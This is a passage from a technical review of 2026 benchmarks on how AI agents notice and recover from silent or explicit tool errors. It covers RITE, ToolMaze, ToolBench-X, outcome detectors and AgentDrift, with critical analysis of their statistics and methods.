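To check the judge, Zhang and colleagues recruited six people through a campus forum and had three of them label each of 100 runs. The majority label matched the judge's on 76 runs. The judge was stricter in 22 of the 24 disagreements, and it accepted 69 answers overall, compared with 89 for the majority. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the participants sometimes accepted answers that were broadly on topic, while the judge accepted only complete and supported ones.

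This disagreement matters because the participants accepted at least 70% of the answers from runs with a silent error, while the judge's average for such runs in the main results was 33%. The sample contained 37 of these runs, and the participants rejected only 11 answers in total, so they accepted at least 26 of the 37. The sample may also have been unusually easy, because the expected number of successes for this mix of runs, based on the main results, was about 53, and the judge found 69.

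The participants were probably too lenient, because each labelled 50 runs in a task advertised as taking about 50 minutes, which left about a minute to read each one. Still, the 33% could be well below the share of answers that a careful reader would accept. The comparison between the three versions is more reliable, since the same judge applied the same rule to each. But Zhang and colleagues report the judge's agreement with people only for the whole sample. If the judge was harsher on runs with a silent error than on the others, the true loss is less than half.

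### Noticing

Recovery can fail at the first step if the agent does not notice the error. Zhang and colleagues count an error as noticed only if the agent's reasoning says that something is wrong with the result and the agent then responds, for example by calling the source again or consulting a tool it has not used before. By this measure, agents noticed the silent error in 20.8% to 33.6% of runs and the explicit failure in 46.8% to 59.4%. The participants' labels matched this measure on 87 of the 100 runs, better than they matched the judge of success.

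Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found much higher rates with a looser definition, which required only that the agent treat a result as a problem. He tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, with agents that ran each task from the start. They treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs, where the call had succeeded. Zhang and colleagues give no such rate for their correct histories, so a few of the agents that noticed a wrong value might have questioned the right one too.

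In one run, GLM-5.2 didn't notice the wrong value. The request mentioned interests in news about CATL, a Chinese battery maker, and in earning extra money with AI. It asked the agent to choose finance or pets as the user's field and to produce keywords for recommending live streams. The experimenters had changed the category of an article in the user's history from "finance, stocks" to "pet, cat".

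The agent took the long time the user had spent reading the article as strong evidence of an interest in pets. It then looked up summaries of the user's short videos, which covered comedy, daily life and public speaking. None of them concerned pets, but the agent treated the lack of finance videos as support for its guess. It called a tool that generates keywords, received terms such as "canned cat food" and "cat litter", and recommended them. Every call after the first wrong value worked properly, yet the error spread from one article's label to a list of products. The request also mentioned a battery maker, which suggested finance, but the agent never weighed this against the label.

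The averages imply that agents still succeeded in about 28% of the runs where they didn't notice the silent error. They noticed it in about 24% of runs and succeeded in roughly half of those, so the other runs must account for the rest of the 33% overall success rate. Some agents may have found the right value elsewhere. In at least one unit, the request contained it. Such runs would be silent recoveries, but Zhang and colleagues do not count them separately.

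### Calling the source again

Noticing a problem helps most if the agent goes back to the tool that produced the value. When agents noticed the silent error, they succeeded in 65.5% of runs where they re-queried that tool, compared with 38.7% of runs where they did something else, such as consulting another tool.

Agents re-queried the source in only 147 (9%) of the 1,575 valid runs with a silent error. In 57.8% of the runs where the agent noticed the error, the latest result from the source was still the wrong one. GLM-5.2 detected 21.7% of the errors but re-queried in only 7.1% of its runs, and it kept the smallest share of its success.

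The 27-point difference between runs with and without a re-query probably overstates the benefit of re-querying, because the agents chose when to do it and may have done so mostly where it was obvious which call to repeat. Among the eight open-weight models, those that re-queried more tended to keep more of their success (correlation 0.49), but with only eight models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.22).

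Of the 147 re-queries, 87 produced the correct value, nearly always on the first attempt. None produced the planted wrong value, because each error in the benchmark occurred only once. The other 60 produced something else. A likely reason is that the agent changed the arguments. RITE returns the recorded response only for a matching call, and otherwise may return a different recorded response or a live one.

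### Losing a correction

About a third of the runs in which the agent noticed the error and re-queried the source still failed. Zhang and colleagues read the trajectories of the 60 re-queries that matched neither value, focusing on failed runs where the agent had obtained usable evidence. They describe three ways agents lost that evidence but don't report how common each was.

In **reasoning overwrite**, the agent uses the corrected evidence but later replaces it with a rule of its own. The worked example is a run by Qwen3.6-35B on a live stream. The agent had to collect the comments from the opening warm-up and give the sentiment of the last one. It inherited a request for comments whose start and end times were both 140 seconds too late, but the re-query returned the exact correct value.

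1. The agent sent the request, and the comment tool rejected it because it also lacked the identifier of the stream.
2. To add the identifier, the agent called the tool that builds such requests again, using the times given in the task. It received the identifier and the correct times.
3. It fetched 482 comments, the last of which arrived in the final second of the interval.
4. It asked for a transcript of the speech and for markers showing the stages of the stream. Both calls returned nothing.
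5. Without markers, it decided that a warm-up lasts ten minutes, and reported a reaction sent 66 seconds after the start as the last comment.

The agent corrected the silent error almost by accident, while it was repairing an explicit one. Later, it replaced the end time given in the task with its own guess of ten minutes, even though it had already used that end time. This mistake is more understandable than its label implies, because the interval in the task lasts just over an hour and ten minutes is arguably a more natural length for a warm-up.

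In **lossy selection**, the agent changes the recovered evidence while choosing from it. One agent had to select one of several topic groups but merged two of them. Another replaced the topic it retrieved with a plausible one of its own. In **unsupported synthesis**, the agent uses the corrected value but adds claims that no tool returned. For example, agents reported a viewer's interests correctly, then added details about how long the person had watched.

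Agents could make these last two kinds of mistake without any planted error. Models failed about 21% of tasks when they had the correct value from the start, and 34.5% of runs in which they noticed the error and re-queried the source. If the two sets of tasks are similarly difficult, more than half of the failures after a re-query would have happened anyway, and the error accounts for the remaining 13 or 14 percentage points.

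*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports a similar gap between finding and repairing errors in ten agents that work through the command line, though these errors were the agents' own. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases on average and detected 61% of their wrong solutions, but left many of the detected errors unrepaired.

### Early and late errors

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the units by where the wrong value appeared in the workflow.

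| Position of the value | Units | Noticed | Success, silent error | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 128 | 26.4% | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| Middle | 26 | 17.5% | 38.4% | 45.2% |
| Late | 13 | 12.2% | 39.5% | 47.0% |

Agents noticed early errors most often but succeeded least often after them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong value may stand out to an agent that takes over early because the agent has a short history to read. They suggest that success is lower because more of the task remains, which gives the wrong value, or an incomplete correction, more chances to affect a later step.

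The second half of this explanation fits the results of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents on long decision-making tasks. An agent's first error usually came early, and its accuracy at each later step never recovered. But the agents made these errors themselves, so an agent that was struggling with a task from the start would show the same pattern.

The table supports the explanation less well than it seems to. Dividing the success rate with the error by the share kept gives the approximate success rate with the correct value, which was 77% for early units, 85% for middle ones and 84% for late ones. The early tasks were therefore harder even without an error. The silent error lowered success by about 46 points in the early units, 47 in the middle ones and 45 in the late ones. Success was lowest after early errors, but the drop hardly depended on position.

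The late group is also very small. If all ten models had failed instead of succeeded on a single late unit, the late success rate would have dropped by 7.7 points, nearly the whole 8.6-point gap between the early and late groups. The two groups may also differ in their mix of workflows and error types.

The history in RITE also always ends at the wrong value, so the agent sees that value as the newest thing in its context. A later error leaves the agent less work to do, but RITE doesn't test errors that have been in the history for, say, twenty steps before the agent needs them. Testing that would require cutting the same recording at several points after the same wrong value.

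### Which wrong values did the most damage

The kind of error mattered more than its position. Zhang and colleagues sorted the wrong values into six types. They defined a seventh, outdated values, but left these out because the agent would have no earlier evidence to recognise them by. The examples in the table are invented. The last column gives the share of units in which, according to GLM-5, the wrong value would change the business outcome, such as which product the system recommends.

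| Type of error | Example | Units | Noticed | Success | Share kept | Changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | "Finance" for "stocks" | 17 | 9.9% | 14.0% | 18.0% | 100% |
| Neighbouring category | "Bonds" for "stocks" | 20 | 12.1% | 19.9% | 29.2% | 95.0% |
| Number in a neighbouring range | Age 38 for age 32 | 32 | 34.2% | 22.4% | 29.7% | 65.6% |
| Similar words, different meaning | "Refund rate" for "return rate" | 40 | 23.1% | 30.7% | 38.2% | 92.5% |
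| Wrong attribute of the right person or thing | "Blockchain" for "local sports" | 35 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 56.2% | 94.3% |
| Similar but wrong person or thing | Another product of the same brand | 23 | 25.8% | 50.7% | 60.8% | 82.6% |

Wrong categories were the hardest to notice and did the most damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent can check a number or an identifier against the response of the tool that produced it, whereas a category looks wrong only in context. For example, "blockchain" seems odd only if the agent knows that the viewer watches football. The two category groups, with 17 and 20 units, are too small to rank against each other, but both have far lower figures than the two types at the bottom of the table.

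Agents noticed wrong numbers more often than other types of error, in about a third of runs, but still succeeded in only 22.4%. Wrong numbers were also the type most likely to leave the outcome unchanged, as with the watch times of 64 and 77 seconds, which are both above the 60-second threshold. But an answer that states the wrong figure can still fail the judge, even if its recommendation is right.

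The wrong value would leave the outcome unchanged in 21 of the 167 units, 11 of them numeric. When Zhang and colleagues excluded all 21, the average share of success kept fell from 41.6% to 40.8%. Harmless errors therefore do not explain the main result, though the researchers used a language model to classify which errors were harmless.

### Telling the agent to doubt every result

Zhang and colleagues tested a prompt called State Checker, which should help if agents fail mostly because they do not notice errors. It tells the agent to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable. Before using a result, the agent must take an extra step to consider whether it needs checking. Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 repeated 81 of the silent-error units with this prompt.

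All three models noticed more errors and re-queried more often, and GLM-5.2's re-query rate more than tripled. Success rose much less, and not at all for Opus. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the remaining bottleneck is using the evidence once models have it.

The small gain is weaker support for this conclusion than it appears. GLM-5.2 re-queried in 7.1% of its original runs. Three times that is about 21%, so nearly four in five runs may still have had no re-query. Suppose a re-query raises an agent's chance of success from 30%, the approximate rate for runs without one, to 65%. Then 15 more re-queries in every 100 runs would add only about 5 successes. The improvement would therefore be modest even if the agents used the new evidence as well as before.

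The result for Opus fits the conclusion better, since Opus noticed more errors and gained nothing. But 81 units are too few to rule out a gain of several points. The comparison also covers only histories with a silent error, so it can't show whether the prompt led agents to reject correct values.

Other experiments suggest that what the prompt asks for matters. Kraishan added one line to the system prompt of two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of wrong values did not improve (60.6% without the line, 59.6% with it). *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, by contrast, reports that instructions to verify lowered adoption of corrupted results with every tool tested, while largely preserving accuracy when the results were correct.

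The clearest improvement came from telling agents to make a specific check. *Experience Rot* studied agents that repeated calls in an outdated form. Telling them to read back the stored data before reporting completion, and to correct any mismatch, raised success from 46% to 91%. When the documentation left out the needed detail, the same instruction raised success from 23% to 69%. With the instruction, agents made 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task in these two cases, compared with about 3 when their experience was still valid.

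The position of an instruction in the prompt also mattered. Success fell to 29% when the experimenters told agents in the system prompt to consult the documentation. It rose to 99% when they put the same instruction next to the request, provided the documentation contained the answer. Kraishan's line was in the system prompt, which may be one reason it had no effect.

### A history that the agent did not write

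Every RITE run begins with work the agent did not do, and agents can behave differently after someone else's work than after their own. In *Experience Rot*, agents learned the outdated call from an earlier task that they had either done themselves or that the experimenters had written for them.

| Earlier task | Read the data back after writing | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 30% | 46% |
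| Written for it, with a step that checks the result | 84% | 88% |
| Written for it, without that step | 17% | 58% |

The agents copied the procedure in the history along with the call. RITE's histories come from fixed workflows, with a neutral reason filled in for each step, and fixed workflows don't usually include a step to check a value. If agents also imitate this lack of checking, RITE may understate how often they would re-query a source in a task of their own. But the effect on success could be positive or negative, because agents in *Experience Rot* succeeded more often with a written history that contained no check than with their own history, even though they read back less.

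An agent that works from the beginning also decides which records to open first, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with the reservations in the customer-service tests. In RITE, the recorded workflow fixes those choices up to the point of the error.

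## Tasks with more than one route: recovering by another tool

In the e-commerce workflows, repeating the original call always gave the agent the right value. If a tool returns the same wrong value every time, the agent needs a different tool. Many tasks allow this, since two weather services or two price feeds can supply the same fact. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests whether agents find the other route.

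### A task as a graph

Each ToolMaze task is a graph of tool calls, where an arrow from one call to another means that the second needs the first's result. Suppose a user wants the price of Apple shares in euros, sent by email. An agent could fetch the price in dollars, convert it and send the email. If another tool gives the price in euros directly, the graph has two routes to the email. Zhu and colleagues built each graph before writing the user's request, so they could list every valid route in advance.

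The 270 tools imitate real services but return fixed answers. The tasks come in four levels, with 100 tasks in each:

- C1 is a single chain of five to seven calls, and no tool has a substitute.
- C2 has a step that the agent can do with a different tool or a short series of tools.
- C3 has a series of calls that the agent can replace with an entirely different series.
- C4 combines several such choices in a longer task, with 11 calls on average.

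The harness plants an error at a chosen step. If several tools can do that step, the error hits whichever one the agent tries first, and the others then work normally. An agent therefore can't avoid the error by happening to pick a working tool first.

### Four kinds of error

Zhu and colleagues classify errors by combining two properties. An error is either explicit or implicit (their term for silent), and either transient, affecting only the first call to a tool, or permanent, affecting every call to it. The table applies these properties to the share price.

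| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Service Temporarily Unavailable" on the first call | "Tool Not Found" on every call |
| Implicit | A price of −50 dollars on the first call, then the right price | A price of −50 dollars on every call |
| Right response | Call the tool again | Use another route, or stop and say so if there is none |

These implicit errors are easier to spot than most of the silent errors in the earlier experiments, because the language model that wrote them was told to make each one detectable by common sense or basic logic alone. Other examples are Tokyo's weather in reply to a question about Beijing, and a result that reports a total of ten items but lists only two. A refund tool that returns 48 dollars instead of 84 would not qualify, because 48 is a plausible amount.

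### The recovery rate

For each kind of error m, the recovery rate is

PRRₘ = Σ recov(τ) · pert(τ) / Σ pert(τ)

where the sums run over all trajectories τ with that kind of error. The term pert(τ) is 1 if the agent encountered the error and 0 if it did not. The term recov(τ) is 1 if the agent then carried out a valid response, which means retrying after a transient error, taking another route, or stopping when the task has become impossible. If 90 of 100 agents encounter the error and 27 of them respond correctly, the rate is 30%.

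### A drop of 37 points

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7 and three Qwen models. Each model attempted the tasks with an ordinary prompt and again with a warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data. The table shows the average recovery rates with the warning. The implicit figures are calculated from the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.

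| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Implicit | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Recovery was lower for implicit errors than for explicit ones, by 53.8 points when the errors were transient and 20.5 points when they were permanent. The gap was smaller for permanent errors because agents handled even the explicit ones badly, so recovery had less room to drop.

The transient gap is the more informative one because the agent only needs to repeat the call, whether it reads "Service Temporarily Unavailable" or a price of −50 dollars. The difference is whether the agent sees a reason to repeat it.

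An experiment in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* supports this reading. It ran seven open-weight models on 180 ToolMaze tasks with a harness that sent every call twice and showed the agent only the second response. The agents succeeded on 60.4% of tasks with an implicit transient error, no worse than the 54.2% on clean tasks. They did not have to notice the error, because the second response was correct. Success across both kinds of implicit error was 43.7%, which implies about 27% for permanent errors if the two kinds were equally common. The harness also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, so it is a poor safeguard for tools that change something.

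Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of clean tasks but only about 6% of tasks with an implicit error of either kind. With the warning, it completed 28% of tasks with a transient error and 25% of those with a permanent one. On transient errors, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 7% to 43%, but Qwen3.5-35B's only from 6% to 8%. The low rates without the warning may be partly due to the prompts, both of which told the agent never to replace a tool result with its own knowledge. An agent could take that as a reason to accept a result of −50 dollars.

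### Longer and more branching tasks

The recovery rate was highest on C2 tasks, where one step has a substitute. As an example, the table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's recovery rates with the warning.

| Level | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Implicit transient | Implicit permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 92.6% | 25.8% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| C2 | 90.3% | 61.1% | 52.1% | 45.7% |
| C3 | 98.0% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 16.0% |
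| C4 | 81.5% | 33.9% | 29.4% | 28.9% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the low C1 figures to the lack of a way around the broken tool. This explanation fits the permanent errors, but after a transient error, repeating the call works equally well in C1 and C2. The jump from 8% to 52% may come from the scoring, because in C2 an agent can also earn credit by calling the substitute. An agent that calls both tools out of habit would get this credit without doubting any result.

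C2 and C3 tasks both have two valid routes on average, but in C3 the agent must replace a whole series of calls, and most of Claude's advantage with permanent errors disappears. C4 tasks are nearly twice as long as C2 tasks, so their results mix the effects of length and branching.

With the warning, GPT-5.5 recovered from 85.7% of explicit permanent errors in C1, where the right response is to stop, but from only 5.2% in C3, where another route existed. The warning included an instruction to stop if no available tool could do a required step, and GPT-5.5 seems to have followed it without first looking for the other route.

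### Do larger models recover better?

For the six open-weight models, Zhu and colleagues fitted straight lines to success on clean tasks and to recovery from tool errors, both against the logarithm of model size. For each tenfold increase in size, success on clean tasks rose by 17.85 points and recovery by 4.88 points. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that improves more slowly as models get larger.

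Six models from four developers are thin evidence for this. They differ in more than size, and models within the Qwen family do not follow the lines closely. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 15 times larger, both solved 44.5% of clean tasks and recovered from about 35% of errors with the warning. The smaller model belongs to a newer generation, which may have made up for its smaller size.

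Comparing the increases in points also exaggerates the difference between them, because the two measures have different averages. With the warning, the six models averaged about 54% on clean tasks and 36% on recovery. The 17.85-point increase on clean tasks is about a third of its average, and the 4.88-point increase on recovery is about a seventh of its average. In relative terms, the first increase is about 2.4 times the second, compared with 3.7 times in points. The recovery figure also pools all four kinds of error. Qwen3.5-35B already recovered from 81% of explicit transient errors, so larger models had little room to improve on that kind. The recovery slope therefore doesn't show how model size affects an agent's response to a wrong value.

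Model size was also a poor guide to recovery in *SecondChance* (2026), a later benchmark in which agents continue a task that already contains an error. When all five received a repair plan, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-35B completed more recoveries than three larger models, including Qwen3-235B. The smaller models were again newer than the larger ones. Complete recovery was rare for all models. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, recovered completely in 16% of attempts without a plan and 27% with one.

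### What the recovery rate reveals about one wrong value

The recovery rate measures how often agents that received a bad result then took one of the accepted corrective actions. It does not measure what the agent did with the bad value before that. For example, an agent might convert −50 dollars into euros, email the result and only then repeat the price lookup, so the error spreads before the agent corrects it.

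A failure to recover also doesn't show whether the agent noticed the error. In one C1 run, the date conversion tool returned corrupted data on every call, and the agent recognised the corruption but called the next tool anyway. In a C4 run, another agent used a corrupted cryptocurrency price in its portfolio calculations without checking it. Both runs count as zero in the recovery rate, although only the first agent noticed the corruption.

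Zhu and colleagues also score recovery separately from the final result. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered from 12.6% of implicit permanent errors in C1 but succeeded on only 3% of those tasks.

A second measure, recovery cost, is meant to capture wasted tool calls. For a successful run, it is 1 minus a fraction, which is the fewest calls that could have finished the task divided by the number the agent made. A failed run always scores 1, even if the agent made no unnecessary calls. Zhu and colleagues interpret the high scores after implicit errors as a sign of many wasted calls, but the failures alone can explain them. With the warning, DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 80% of tasks with an implicit permanent error, and its recovery cost was 79%.

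### Noticing, replanning and recovering as separate scores

Kraishan, whose agents noticed explicit errors far more often than wrong values, also scored several later stages. The tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use, and also included share trading and vehicle control. The six models were three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and only one model in each pair reasons at length before it answers.

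The harness planted one of four errors once in each run. Three were explicit: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth was a plausible wrong value, such as a number altered by 20% to 60%. Kraishan removed the runs in which the agent never triggered the error, which left 1,694 of 1,920.

Kraishan counted a run as recovered only if every field in the simulated environment matched a separate clean run by the same model. This is a strict test, because two clean runs of a task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. This rate was 84.4% for the Claude model that does not reason at length and 41.7% for three of the other models. The recovery rate for each error therefore has to be compared with 63.3%, not 100%.

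| Error | Noticed | Recovered | Called one tool three or more times in a row | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | Not scored | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 1.9 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% | 0.6 |

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. It is also the only error an agent can't fix by repeating or rewording the call, so it comes closest to ToolMaze's permanent errors. The repeated calls were mostly retries with different arguments, and agents made three identical calls in a row in fewer than 2% of runs.

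Agents recovered in 55.7% of runs when they missed the error and in 55.6% when they noticed it. This comparison is misleading because wrong values were the type of error agents were least likely to notice and most likely to recover from. Among runs with the same type of error, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also accounted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.29, which could be due to chance (p = 0.098).

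The recovery score also misses much of the harm a wrong value can do. The harness changed what the agent read and left the environment correct. If an agent reads the wrong fuel level and reports it to the user, the simulated car is in the same state as after a clean run, so the run counts as recovered.

The models that reason at length noticed errors 9.3 points less often than their partners and replanned 10.4 points more often. The Qwen pair had the largest difference on both measures. Recovery was about the same. Kraishan concludes that these models act more but notice less. However, a run counts as replanned whenever the agent's next call differs from the one that went wrong, so an agent that accepts a wrong value and moves on to the next step also counts. Some of the extra replanning may therefore be a result of noticing less.

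All six models date from 2025 or earlier. Another language model scored noticing by reading what the agent wrote, and it agreed with Kraishan's own labels on 85.9% of 92 runs.

### When two sources disagree

An alternative tool can replace a broken one, and if the two return different values, the agent has evidence that one of them is wrong. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes such conflicts in ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks. Each task contains one of five kinds of problem but leaves at least one route to the correct answer.

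In tasks with cross-source conflict, the answer depends on several tools whose results may be incomplete, inconsistent or in different formats. In one task, the agent has to find a discount code that several shops have in common. The agent has to check that it has every result, put the results in the same format and resolve the contradictions, because it can't solve such tasks by taking a vote.

Output drift is easy to confuse with a wrong value. The tool returns the right fact in an unexpected form, for example with a unit added or inside another field, so the agent needs to extract the value rather than doubt it.

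On average, the twelve models solved 58.1% of the tasks with output drift, ranging from 33.0% for Kimi-K2.6 to 75.0% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. Every model did worse on the tasks with cross-source conflict, where the average was 31.9% and Kimi-K2.6 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite again had the lowest and highest scores, at 13.7% and 46.0%.

The 31.9% also covers tasks with missing results and differences in format, so it doesn't measure how often agents chose the right source. Agents might also have found these tasks harder even without the planted problems. Tian and colleagues ran clean versions of only 200 tasks. On that sample, the planted problems lowered success by 35 to 50 points, but the paper doesn't report those results by kind of problem, so they don't show how much of the drop came from conflicting sources.

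After a first failed call, agents most often called the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of runs depending on the model. They gave up at once in fewer than 12% of runs. Models that retried more or switched tools more were not consistently more successful. Tian and colleagues conclude that the right response depends on the problem, so agents fail mainly because they misdiagnose it.

To test this, they gave five models another attempt at the tasks the models had failed in the sample. Ten more rounds of interaction raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with extra rounds and 77.5% with the hint.

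The hint gave agents information they would otherwise have had to find themselves, so the result supports the view that diagnosis is a major obstacle. But Tian and colleagues' prompts also allowed hints to name required inputs or ask the agent to convert a value into a particular form. Such a hint gives the agent part of the repair as well as the diagnosis, which makes it harder to tell which of the two the agent had been missing.

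## Errors that reach the result while the task still scores as a success

Most agents that encountered a silent error in ToolMaze failed the task, so the damage appeared in the score. But a wrong value can also end up in an email or a final answer while the task counts as complete. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) looked for such cases by putting errors modelled on real incidents into ToolMaze tasks.

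### Errors copied from production incidents

The errors in this section come from a published taxonomy of silent failures in a production agent system, based on 22 public incident reports. In one incident, an agent mistook a cached web error page for real content and wrote a confident, invented analysis from it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the system's silent failures.

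Panthi and Abdelfattah had also built a program to detect wrong tool results, and they did not want the errors to be tailored to it. Whoever wrote the errors therefore saw the taxonomy and two sample files, but not the detector's rules. This produced eight types of error, each a fixed procedure for altering a correct result, such as swapping a reference number or shifting values into the wrong field.

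DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro each did the same 80 tasks from ToolMaze's C3 and C4 levels, once with warnings from the detector and once without. The harness altered one result from the tool that ToolMaze's own error would have corrupted, and it changed only the text the model read. Without warnings, the error reached the agent in 76 of 80 tasks with Flash and 74 of 80 with Pro.

This was their second attempt. They discarded the first after an audit found that only 58% of the errors had landed on the intended tool. They disclose that they finalized the revised procedure after seeing the first results.

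### Following a value through a run

A program then searched each run for the altered text. If the harness had inserted a distinctive value of at least eight characters, the program looked for that value in later tool calls and in the final answer. Suppose a booking tool returned the wrong reference, QX-7741902, and the agent emailed it to the customer. The search would find the reference in the arguments of the email call.

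| Runs without warnings | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a trackable wrong value | 61 | 61 |
| Wrong value reappeared later | 12 | 15 |
| Wrong value reappeared and the task still passed | 7 | 10 |

Wrong values spread in 27 of 122 trackable runs (22%), and 17 of those 27 (63%) passed. Both models received the same errors on the same tasks, so the 27 runs may cover far fewer than 27 separate situations. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% interval around the 63% would run from about 44% to 78%.

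Panthi and Abdelfattah call the count a lower bound. The search would miss the 48-dollar order price from the refund example, which is too short to track, and the 42-dollar refund calculated from it. It would also miss any value that the agent paraphrased. But it would wrongly count an agent that quoted a suspicious value to report it. Such false positives probably matter less for the 17 runs that passed, since an agent that gives up on a solvable task usually fails it.

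### What a completion check misses

Without warnings, Flash completed 54 of the 80 tasks and Pro completed 52, or 66% overall. Runs where a wrong value had spread passed 63% of the time, so the score was almost useless for detecting these errors.

Comparing average scores would not have helped either. The same two models completed 65% of 57 other ToolMaze tasks that had no planted error. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty, but a developer with only these figures would reasonably conclude that the incident errors did no harm.

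A completion check tests whether the agent did the required work, not whether every value it passed on was true. The harness altered only what the agent read, so the simulated environment stayed correct. Kraishan's recovery score also did not test whether every value the agent passed on was true.

Some of the 17 errors may have been harmless, like the e-commerce errors that left the business outcome unchanged. The search counts errors in tasks that still scored as successes, and it counts a wrong booking reference in a customer's email the same as a wrong label that nobody reads. The number of users these errors would have harmed is unknown.

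A language model added as a judge may still miss these errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a deployed agent that takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. Its built-in judge caught 2 of the 9 problem patterns that human reviewers found. In a batch of 100 rounds, the judge flagged no turns, while the reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. These problems come from a single system and were not limited to wrong tool results.

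### Which errors are visible from outside

The detector learns rules from clean runs, for example that a price is always positive, that the flight number in a result matches the one in the request, or that a currency belongs to a known set. It then checks each new tool result against these rules. Neither step uses a language model. The table shows how many errors of each type the detector caught.

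| Type of error | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failed execution with the error swallowed | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 |
| Values shifted into the wrong fields | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Out-of-date status | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Web error with its cause removed | 3 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Error page delivered as content | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Invented content from a polluted context | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Wrong reference number | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
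| Result cut short at a limit | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

In the Flash runs, the detector caught 25 of 30 errors that broke a rule about structured values, 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text, and 4 of the remaining 19 errors. With both models, it caught slightly under half of the errors overall.

A program can reject a price of −50 dollars without knowing the right price, but catching a paragraph that ends early or a reference number from another booking requires knowing the correct value or looking it up. A wrong price of 48 dollars would also pass the program's checks, unless a rule compared it with another field in the same result, such as the amount paid.

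Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran the detector on recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.80% of the responses. They did not check every flag, but one was an error message inside a response marked as successful.

### Warnings that left the score unchanged

When the detector found a broken rule, the harness added a warning to the result, with a list of tools the agent could try next. The agent could ignore the warning. On the incident errors, the warnings had no net effect on completion. Flash completed 54 of 80 tasks with or without them. With warnings, it completed three tasks it had failed without them, and failed three it had completed. Pro stayed at 52, with four tasks changing in each direction.

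The same kind of warning worked much better on ToolMaze's own silent errors, raising completion across four models from 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) to 90 of 320 (28.1%). In a later test, a warning without the list of tools had no measurable effect, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Being shown another way to proceed apparently helped the agents more than being told that a result was suspect.

The warnings had more room to help with ToolMaze's own errors, which usually stopped the agent from finishing, than with the incident errors, which usually did not. A test on 50 retail tasks from τ-bench shows the same contrast. When the order tool returned an impossible order status, Flash completed 6 tasks without warnings and 20 with them. When the tool returned payment totals that did not add up, Flash completed 35 tasks with or without warnings.

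The unchanged score on the incident errors is therefore hard to interpret. The warnings may have kept some wrong values out of emails and final answers. That would not have raised the completion score, because most of those runs passed anyway. Panthi and Abdelfattah report how many wrong values spread in runs without warnings, but not in runs with them, so their results don't show whether the warnings had this effect.

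### Financial advice over 23 turns

A score can also miss an error because it measures the wrong quality. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDrift*, tested this with agents that recommend shares. They replayed 23 turns of conversation for each of ten users from a set of financial dialogues. At every turn, the agent fetched market data, could read news headlines, and returned a ranked list of shares from ten companies.

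Each company had a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). A user with low risk tolerance should receive shares scored 2 or less, and a user with moderate tolerance should receive shares scored 3 or less.

Wu and colleagues ran each conversation once with clean data and once with corrupted data. To corrupt the data, they replaced each risk score r with 6 − r, so Tesla went from 5 to 1 and the telephone company Verizon from 1 to 5. They also adjusted the price statistics to match the false scores, added headlines that supported them, and inserted a risky investment fund with a displayed risk of 1.

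In the first turn of one conversation, a user with low risk tolerance asked for the best shares. With clean data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil, all with true risk scores of 1 or 2. With corrupted data, it applied the same limit of 2 but recommended Simon Property Group, 3M and Amazon, all with a true risk score of 4. Its reasoning was sound in both cases.

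### A ranking score that barely moved

Researchers commonly grade recommendations with NDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. It rewards a list for placing the most relevant items near the top:

DCG = Σₖ rel(k) / log₂(k + 1)

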